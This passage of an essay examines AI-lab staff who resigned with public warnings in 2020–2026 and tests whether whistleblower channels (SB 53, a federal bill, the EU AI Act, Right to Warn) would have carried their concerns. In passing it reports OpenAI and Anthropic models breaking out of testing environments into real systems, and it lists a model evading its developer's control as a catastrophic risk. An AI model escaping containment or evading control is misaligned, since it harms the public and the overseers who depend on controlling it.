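William Saunders left the same team in February 2024. When people first asked why, he answered "no comment". Seven months after leaving, he testified before the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman and Amodei in 2023. Hendrix's transcript lists the other witnesses as Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, told the witnesses they "saw firsthand how those companies dealt with safety issues". He also recalled Altman sitting in his office and assuring him there would be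 safeguards.

Unlike the witnesses who testified alongside Altman at his hearing, Saunders had worked at OpenAI. He told senators that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This claim mattered to anyone worried about foreign spies, and an auditor with access to OpenAI's security records could have confirmed or refuted it. Saunders also said that AGI might arrive in as little as three years, which nobody could check at the time.

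The senators are not known to have demanded the records. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley already had a draft framework for regulating AI, and Blumenthal asked the witnesses how to strengthen it. Congress did not enact the framework. The Senate committee heard evidence from Mitchell more than three years after Google fired her, so the effects of a public dispute can take years to appear.

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, gave notice at OpenAI a few hours before she learned that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. In a public statement a week later, she said she shared their concerns and had others about how the company made decisions, kept records, enforced its policies and accounted for its actions. An overseer ought to examine all of these, but she gave no examples, so a director who took her seriously would have had to begin with a general review. Her statement did establish that she had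 made her decision independently, so it was separate evidence from Leike's.

Rosie Campbell left OpenAI at the end of 2024, when it dissolved her team, which worked on preparing for AGI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony in the Musk trial on 7 May 2026. She said the company had become less focused on research and more on products, and that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. She thought OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without the kind of work her team did.

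OpenAI's lawyer responded by asking whether developing AI required enormous computing power, such as the Microsoft deals supplied. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed it but said the mission did not necessarily. Anyone could verify that OpenAI had dissolved the team and could compare the directors' careers. Whether this betrayed the mission was a matter of opinion, and The Mendocino Voice does not report that she described any specific breach, such as the test in India. The verdict was based on a time limit and did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

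### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Several people left with public warnings over the next two years. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had quit OpenAI and that the pace of AI development terrified him. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that the world was in peril from AI and many other threats. Days later Zoë Hitzig wrote in the New York Times that she had left OpenAI over its use of advertising in ChatGPT. All three resignations drew press coverage, but no government or board is known to have changed a decision because of them.

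Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached a much larger audience. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent about three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly.

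Coxon's most surprising claim was that people building AI privately believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Outsiders normally cannot check what engineers say to one another, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was correct. Hubinger was the colleague who put the risk of extinction above 10%. He wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but also that current models posed no such threat and that Anthropic was "trying its best". His reply was stronger confirmation than most whistleblowers get, though it confirmed only what people at the company feared.

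Coxon had less to say about misconduct. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried about what the pressure to win would lead it to do, and he had worked there for only four months. Even a regulator who believed him would have had no specific document to request, whereas Amodei's 2020 notes contained dates, names and at least one contract.

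His finances were more complicated than early reports suggested. He had left Anthropic before any equity there vested, so he did not gain from its rising value. But he kept his stake in OpenAI, and at Stanford University that November he called it "blood money" while admitting that he liked money, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). After people mocked him, he promised to give its full value to AI safety organisations. The episode embarrassed him more than it weakened his claims, because holding OpenAI shares is hardly a motive for attacking the company.

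The next day Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already called for AI regulation, agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development. Within a week Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all said that development should slow down. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with uniting Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block dangerous models. The article quotes none of the three on why they acted. Its claim that Congress had ignored earlier insiders is exaggerated, since a Senate subcommittee had invited Saunders to testify.

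Politicians and executives had plenty of reason to talk about slowing down even without Coxon's posts. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems, and both had paused some evaluations before Coxon resigned. The posts may still have affected the timing. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, calls them the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people reveal opinions they already held once they see others doing so. That fits Hubinger's reply and Geoffrey Irving's decision to criticise Altman only after the board had dismissed him. Nobody has tested it, though, and thezvi strongly sympathises with the people who resigned.

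Investors were less swayed by Coxon's resignation. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion while Coxon stood among protesters outside its headquarters. The company's valuation fell to about $1.3 trillion on the first day, but nothing connects the fall with him. Investors had read the most widely seen resignation in the industry's history and still bought the shares. This makes it harder to believe that a few critical sentences from Amodei in 2021 would have kept Microsoft from putting money into OpenAI.

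### The New York City Council hearing

Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October 2026, four weeks after he resigned. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that he came at the request of Julie Menin, the council's speaker, who wanted to pass a package of AI bills. Kokotajlo testified remotely, as did Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit did not appear, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against it.

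Coxon told the council that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. The council was considering bills that would require a "kill switch" for rogue systems. He said a kill switch might help in the short term but would not be enough. The bills would also require independent checks on some systems before companies used them in the city, and would let people sue developers for certain harms. A city can do little about how a company trains a model in California, so Menin hoped mainly to prompt other governments to act.

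The companies' answers were more informative. Menin asked each representative to give a number for the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know and that the number didn't matter, because even 1% would be unacceptable. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), she added that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. Menin called the response "flippant at best". I think it was useful, because OpenAI now has a public standard, and a later overseer can ask to see that case for any given model.

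Council members also asked about three researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. According to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the company accused them of sharing information about rogue AI agents. Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know whether that was the reason, but that OpenAI's policies protect employees who report safety concerns. The question would have been hard to ask in 2021, because few outsiders then followed who left AI companies and why. But the council still did not learn why the researchers were dismissed, because OpenAI had sent a representative who said she did not know.

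### David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's safety culture

Two days before the hearing, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic about why he had just left OpenAI. In three and a half years there, he had helped draft its Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. The News International rightly put the reports in its headline, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Few outsiders read anything else about a new model's safety, and the man who had overseen the reports now thought the company was not careful enough.

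Robinson argued that OpenAI relied on releasing systems and fixing problems as they appeared, and that it needed the layers of protection used in nuclear power and aviation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes a spokesperson as replying that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". OpenAI also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring of models in training, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

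Criticism of a company's culture is hard to verify, but Robinson's included a claim that a director could quickly check against a staff list. As far as he knew, he had never worked with a colleague at OpenAI who had experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or nuclear reactors from melting down. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, publicly called the core of his criticism "substantial and correct". Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research there, said he regretted helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment", because it had given companies an excuse to be sloppy. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, replied that the approach had been a massive success and was how people had learned about the dangers.

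Achiam openly agreed with a departing colleague while still working at OpenAI, as Hubinger had done at Anthropic a few weeks earlier. After the 2020 departures, none of the colleagues whom Anthropic's founders left behind at OpenAI is known to have publicly confirmed or corrected their account at the time. Outsiders can trust an accusation much more when someone with no new employer to promote confirms it. The three dismissals suggest that current staff are safer giving opinions than sharing information.

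### Which outcomes can be traced to a resignation

An outcome counts as traceable in the table if an overseer or company was responding to the person's specific claim and had no equally good reason to act without it. "Partly" means the resignation supplied a witness or an example for something already under way.

| Outcome | Connection with the person | Traceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional letter to Google, December 2020 | Asked about Gebru's departure | Yes |
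| Google's new rules on research and exits, 2021 | Came with the end of the inquiry into her case | Yes |
| Senators' call for a racial equity audit, June 2021 | Gebru was one example of several | Partly |
| OpenAI's retreat on vested equity, May 2024 | Kokotajlo's refusal helped expose the terms | Yes, with leaked documents |
| Microsoft's correction about India, June 2024 | Kokotajlo made the claim it had denied | Yes |
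| OpenAI's restated 20% promise, August 2024 | Senators asked about it after Leike's complaint | Probably |
| Senate hearing, September 2024 | Saunders testified, but the hearings had begun in 2023 | Partly |
| Sanders's promise of a bill, September 2026 | He endorsed Coxon's warning but already wanted regulation | Partly |
| Executives' calls for a slowdown, September 2026 | Came days after Coxon's posts and weeks after the break-outs | Not shown |
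| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's bill, September 2026 | Only the timing | Not shown |
| New York City Council hearing, October 2026 | Menin invited Coxon to support her bills | Partly |

The clearest effects of the public resignations are small: a letter, some new office procedures, a contract term, a corrected statement and a reworded promise. In each case, someone had named something the company could change or explain without giving up a product. No decision to delay a model, replace an executive or withhold an investment can be traced to the resignations. Those with the largest audiences came with the broadest claims, and their effects are the hardest to separate from those of other events that month.

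This list probably makes public criticism look more effective than it usually is, since resignations that nobody noticed would not be on it. It may also miss effects that leave no record. A director may have asked a harder question after reading Krueger's statement, or a researcher may have turned down a job. Companies may also behave better because they expect the next person who leaves to speak publicly.

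Audience size explains only some of the difference between the cases. Kokotajlo had far fewer readers than Coxon but got a specific denial withdrawn. Gebru got questions from Congress two years before ChatGPT came out. Still, someone who complained about OpenAI in early 2021 would have found few reporters able to follow up and no committee preparing a hearing on AI laboratories.

Amodei's allegation about the Microsoft veto most resembles Kokotajlo's claim about India. It was specific, it also concerned OpenAI and Microsoft, and documents could settle at least part of it. If Amodei had published it in 2021, the companies might have had to say whether the veto existed. The Indian case also suggests that they might have denied it at first, and that nobody outside would have had to act once they admitted it.

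## Whether today's reporting channels would have carried the concerns of 2020

Microsoft withdrew its denial about India because a former OpenAI employee had gone to a newspaper. Legislators, regulators and some companies have since created other ways for AI staff to report concerns. An imagined case can test whether these would have made a difference in 2020. In December of that year, a senior OpenAI employee believes that the chief executive misleads his colleagues and that the company's safety commitments are weakening, but she knows of no crime. She resembles Dario Amodei, except that she hasn't demanded power and isn't about to start a rival company, which makes her case easier than his.

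### The channels of 2020

| Channel | Who could use it | What it covered | Who received the report | Protection | Did her case fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC | Ban on retaliation and on contracts that impede reports | Only if OpenAI had misled investors |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of public companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Fraud on shareholders | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay | No |
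| National Labor Relations Act | Employees below supervisor level | Joint action over working conditions | National Labor Relations Board | Ban on retaliation | No, she was too senior |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee in the state | Suspected breaches of any law | Public agencies, people in authority at the company | Ban on retaliation | Only if she suspected a breach |
| Charity supervision | Anyone | Misuse of a charity's assets, breaches of directors' duties | State attorneys general | None of its own | Partly |
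| OpenAI's board | Anyone | Anything | Directors, including Altman | None, unless she reported a breach of law | Yes |

Most of these channels required her to suspect that someone had broken the law. She could have gone to the SEC if she thought OpenAI had misled its investors, but Microsoft, the largest, already knew the terms of its own contract.

The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 law on corporate fraud, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Congress closed that gap in 2010, and the Supreme Court later extended the protection to the staff of public companies' contractors. A lawyer for an OpenAI employee might have tried to argue that OpenAI was a contractor of Microsoft, but the employee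 would still have needed to report fraud to be protected.

California's general whistleblower law was more lenient. It protects an employee who reports something she has reasonable cause to believe is illegal, even if she turns out to be wrong. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the general law does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

The state attorneys general were the best outside channel for these concerns. OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation based in California, and both states' attorneys general supervise charities. They can examine whether directors are using a charity's assets for its stated purpose, even when no crime is alleged. A departing employee could have argued that a Microsoft veto over acquisitions made it impossible to keep the charter's promise to help a safer rival. An official could have answered that directors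 may make a bad deal in good faith, and in 2020 few officials would have known how to interpret the charter. This channel has since grown stronger. In October 2025, both offices let OpenAI reorganise its for-profit arm only after it accepted conditions, some of them about safety.

The board was the only channel open to a complaint about lawful conduct. It was also the one the Anthropic group reportedly tried.

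### The letter and the complaint of 2024

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published the open letter Right to Warn. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Right to Warn describes exactly the difficulty she faced, which is that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

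The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. First, companies would not use non-disparagement agreements against risk-related criticism, or withhold vested benefits to punish it. Second, they would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Third, they would let them raise risk-related concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. Fourth, they would not retaliate against anyone who published risk-related confidential information after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should try it first.

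These principles fit her worry about safety commitments well but may not cover her worry about the chief executive, because they apply to "risk-related" concerns and the third is limited to concerns about the company's "technologies". OpenAI could have treated a dispute over what Altman told Microsoft as a personnel matter. She could have replied that the contract determined whether OpenAI was able to keep a safety promise. The letter is not legally binding, so the company would have settled the argument itself.

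Four weeks later, a different or perhaps overlapping group went to the SEC. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported on a letter of 1 July to the commission's chair, written on behalf of "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers. The letter referred to a formal complaint and asked the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024) reported that the SEC said it does not comment on whether such a submission exists.

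Senator Chuck Grassley, who had a copy of the letter, followed up with Altman on 1 August (Grassley, 2024). He asked for the revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations into OpenAI since 2023. He also asked how often employees had requested OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether they had received it. Employees should not need permission for such disclosures, so any number of requests above zero would have been informative.

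The complaint was about OpenAI's contracts and was based on an SEC rule from 2011. If OpenAI had given our employee a similar contract in 2020, she could have reported it to the SEC then, but she would have had no channel for the concerns the company wanted her to keep quiet about. A public penalty would still have given outsiders reason, three years earlier, not to mistake former employees' silence for contentment.

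### The newer laws

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | Who receives it | Protection | Does her case fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on dangers | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Ban on retaliation and on contracts that prevent reports | No |
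| California's SB 53, on breaches | Any employee, through the general law | Breaches of SB 53 | Public agencies, people in authority at the company | Ban on retaliation | Partly |
| Federal bill (not in force) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, neglected dangers, weak security | Agencies, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | People with a professional link to the company | Breaches of the Act | The EU's AI Office, among others | Anonymity, and a ban on retaliation where EU law governs the contract | Partly |

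SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/300 of the threshold, so the law would not have covered OpenAI in 2020. Testing the law against the concerns of 2020 therefore only makes sense if we imagine an employee who holds them at today's OpenAI.

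The main whistleblower section (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025) gives the most protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most staff whose work involves safety, but a court may have to decide. A vice president of safety would have a better claim to be covered than a vice president of research.

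Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the exact threshold for a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material. By developing, storing, using or deploying a foundation model, the company must stand to contribute materially to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damaged or lost. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

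- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A danger to exactly 50 people falls short of the threshold. So does a series of separate accidents that together kill hundreds, as LawAI points out. Our employee's distrust of Altman is nowhere near it. Jacob Coxon's September 2026 warning comes closer, because loss of control is on the list, but a forecast about the whole industry is hardly a "specific" danger.

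She would do better to report a breach of SB 53 itself, which any employee may do. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about those risks or how they manage them. This makes some broken promises illegal. If a company's framework requires a safety panel to approve a release, an employee can now report a release made without that approval. The unreviewed test in India might have qualified as a breach.

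But a company may still weaken its framework if it publishes a justification, so she could not report the weakening itself. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators also narrowed the rule on false statements by exempting those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Most of Altman's alleged deceptions were things he told colleagues in private, which would matter under SB 53 only if the company had repeated them in its public account of catastrophic risk.

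Its rules for internal reports would probably have helped her most. A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It must update the employee every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. In 2020 Altman sat on the board that would have heard a complaint about him. Today the other directors could receive a written complaint without Altman getting a copy. The complaint would have to concern a reportable danger or breach, but she could also include her concerns about his honesty.

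This is an improvement, but LawAI found several weaknesses. The law allows reports made in good faith but protects people from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for their belief, so she could use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company identified and punished her. The law also doesn't forbid the company from working out who she was, and very few people knew what she knew. Nor does it say who must run the channel, so the company's own lawyers could.

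If she qualified, she would only have to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. She could also ask a court for a temporary order during the case. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. The law also doesn't protect relatives, which would have mattered in 2020, when one of the executives who left was the sister of another and the wife of a director.

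### The federal bill

Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has to consider it first. The bill was still before that committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

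The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill, would fix several faults in the other laws. It explicitly covers former employees and contractors. It allows reports to any member of Congress, whereas SB 53's term "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. Employees could not waive these rights or be required to go to arbitration first, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not block a protected report. The bill also covers security lapses that could allow the theft of an advanced model, the kind of lapse William Saunders described to senators in 2024.

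Besides breaches of federal law, the bill covers a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of victims, so it is broader than SB 53, but it still requires a specific danger, and our employee has none to report. Gitau and colleagues object that a whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response. An employer could defend itself by citing any response, however cosmetic. Gitau and colleagues work with organisations that campaign for AI whistleblowers, but their objection is sound. Our employee would face this problem as soon as Altman said he had raised her concern with Microsoft.

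Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to mention equity explicitly, because courts have not settled whether double back pay includes unvested shares. They cite self-reported figures in which Anthropic's engineers receive a median of about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. Excluding equity would make double back pay worth much less to senior staff.

### The European channel

Article 87 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) extends the EU's general Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* offers a secure inbox where people professionally connected to a provider can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the makers of general-purpose models, confirms receipt within seven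 working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It then gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to act on a report. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Directive's protection for people who report breaches of the Act was due to begin the same day.

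An employee in San Francisco can use the inbox if her company's models fall under the Act. She would probably have to rely on anonymity because, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the protection against retaliation applies to people whose contracts fall under EU law. The initiative says the channel also accepts reports of activities that could endanger "public trust". That might include a chief executive misleading his colleagues, but the AI Office can act only on breaches of the Act. She would have a strong case if she could show that the company had misdescribed its risk assessments to the AI Office, but Altman's account of a negotiation with Microsoft would be outside the office's remit.

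### What companies can do themselves

SB 53 requires large developers to tell covered employees about their rights every year or to display a notice at work, but its whistleblower section does not require them to publish their internal reporting rules. *Call on AI Companies* urged companies to publish these rules and complained that major AI companies had not done so. It argued that researchers naturally raise concerns with colleagues first, especially when a case is less clear-cut than bribery or accounting fraud, so the internal system has to work. Our employee's case is one of these less clear-cut ones. If a policy is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a complaint about the chief executive goes to an independent director or to somebody who reports to him.

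OpenAI and Anthropic have both limited their non-disparagement terms since 2024, but confidentiality agreements would still cover nearly everything she knew.

Paul Christiano had suggested a remedy for this in *Honest organizations*, a blog post he wrote in February 2018 while working at OpenAI. Under his scheme, which Beth Barnes later recommended, an organization would mark certain statements and staff could object to them anonymously. If OpenAI had marked Altman's claim of December 2020 that its focus on safety research had "never been stronger", Barnes could have disputed it without proving a crime, revealing a contract or resigning. Readers would at least have seen that someone inside disagreed.

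The scheme works only if the company marks the statements that matter and cannot identify the objectors. A company could mark only the promises it expected to keep. A malicious objection would look the same as an honest one, though several objections to the same sentence would be hard to dismiss. No large AI company is known to use the scheme.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company would not depend on employees to come forward. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records in 2020 could have compared the two lists of GPT-3 customers and found out whether management had bypassed its approval process, as Amodei suspected. But the evaluator would have had no obvious reason to read the Microsoft contract, and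 even less reason to sit in on the negotiations.

Outside evaluators also need protection. Gitau and colleagues note that evaluators may see a company report only its best results, or release a model after tests had flagged serious risks. The federal bill would not protect them against the company they inspect, because they work for another organisation, and LawAI found the same gap in SB 53. A company could also stop inviting an organisation whose staff had embarrassed it, which may be a stronger deterrent than a lawsuit for evaluators who depend on access.

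Insiders can also seek advice before they report anything. Through the AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service, they can put anonymous questions to independent experts without having to reveal confidential information. Our employee could have asked whether a veto over acquisitions was normal in an investment contract, and whether it was compatible with a promise like the charter's.

### Trade secrets and complaints from rivals

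Companies can reasonably object that a channel covering more subjects would carry more confidential material and attract more people with a grudge or a competing product. One of the quarrels at OpenAI in 2020 was over who got to meet Barack Obama. A regulator that invited complaints about executives' characters would receive many about disputes like this, and would need staff to sort through them.

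CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a separate complaint tool open to companies as well as individuals, so Anthropic could already, in principle, file a complaint against OpenAI in Europe. The tool accepts only complaints about alleged breaches of AI Act rules that the AI Office has the power to enforce. Complainants must give their names, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, so officials can take a competitor's motives into account. Requiring names seems a better safeguard than excluding rivals, who sometimes know the most. Amodei would have been a rival within months of leaving OpenAI.

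Confidential reports to officials pose little threat to trade secrets. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has allowed people to confidentially disclose a trade secret to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of law. The trade-secret objection is stronger against publication, and the Right to Warn signatories conceded much of it when they agreed to use an adequate private process first. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. Gitau and colleagues propose that the federal bill protect it when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. That protection would not help someone whose main evidence was a pattern of behaviour.

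### Concerns that still have no channel

People can report a judgment of character only by connecting it to a particular statement and a rule that the statement broke. Amodei's notes included statements and dates, but usually no such rule existed. SB 53 and the AI Act have since created some. Concerns about priorities are harder to report, because a company may legally give its safety researchers less computing power or ignore their advice about a release, unless it has committed otherwise in a legally enforceable document. Even Jan Leike's complaint, which concerned a published promise of 20% of computing power, would have been covered by SB 53 only if the promise had been part of OpenAI's framework or its statements about catastrophic risk.

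SB 53's main section refers to employees but doesn't mention former employees, such as those who leave to found a competitor. The federal bill would cover former employees, and might even stop a company from retaliating by excluding them from tender offers. But people who have started a rival company need protection from their old employer less than they need someone to report to who will believe them. If they had signed a mutual non-disparagement agreement, none of these laws would clearly free them to speak to a funder, an investor or a journalist.

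The recipients of reports also have very few duties. Under SB 53, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law, and LawAI found no federal agency with established authority over catastrophic AI risks. The AI Office promises feedback but decides for itself whether to investigate. A company must send monthly updates to an employee who reports anonymously, but it may decide to do nothing about the report. Its directors must receive the report, but they may hear the complaint and keep the chief executive, as OpenAI's board reportedly did in 2020.
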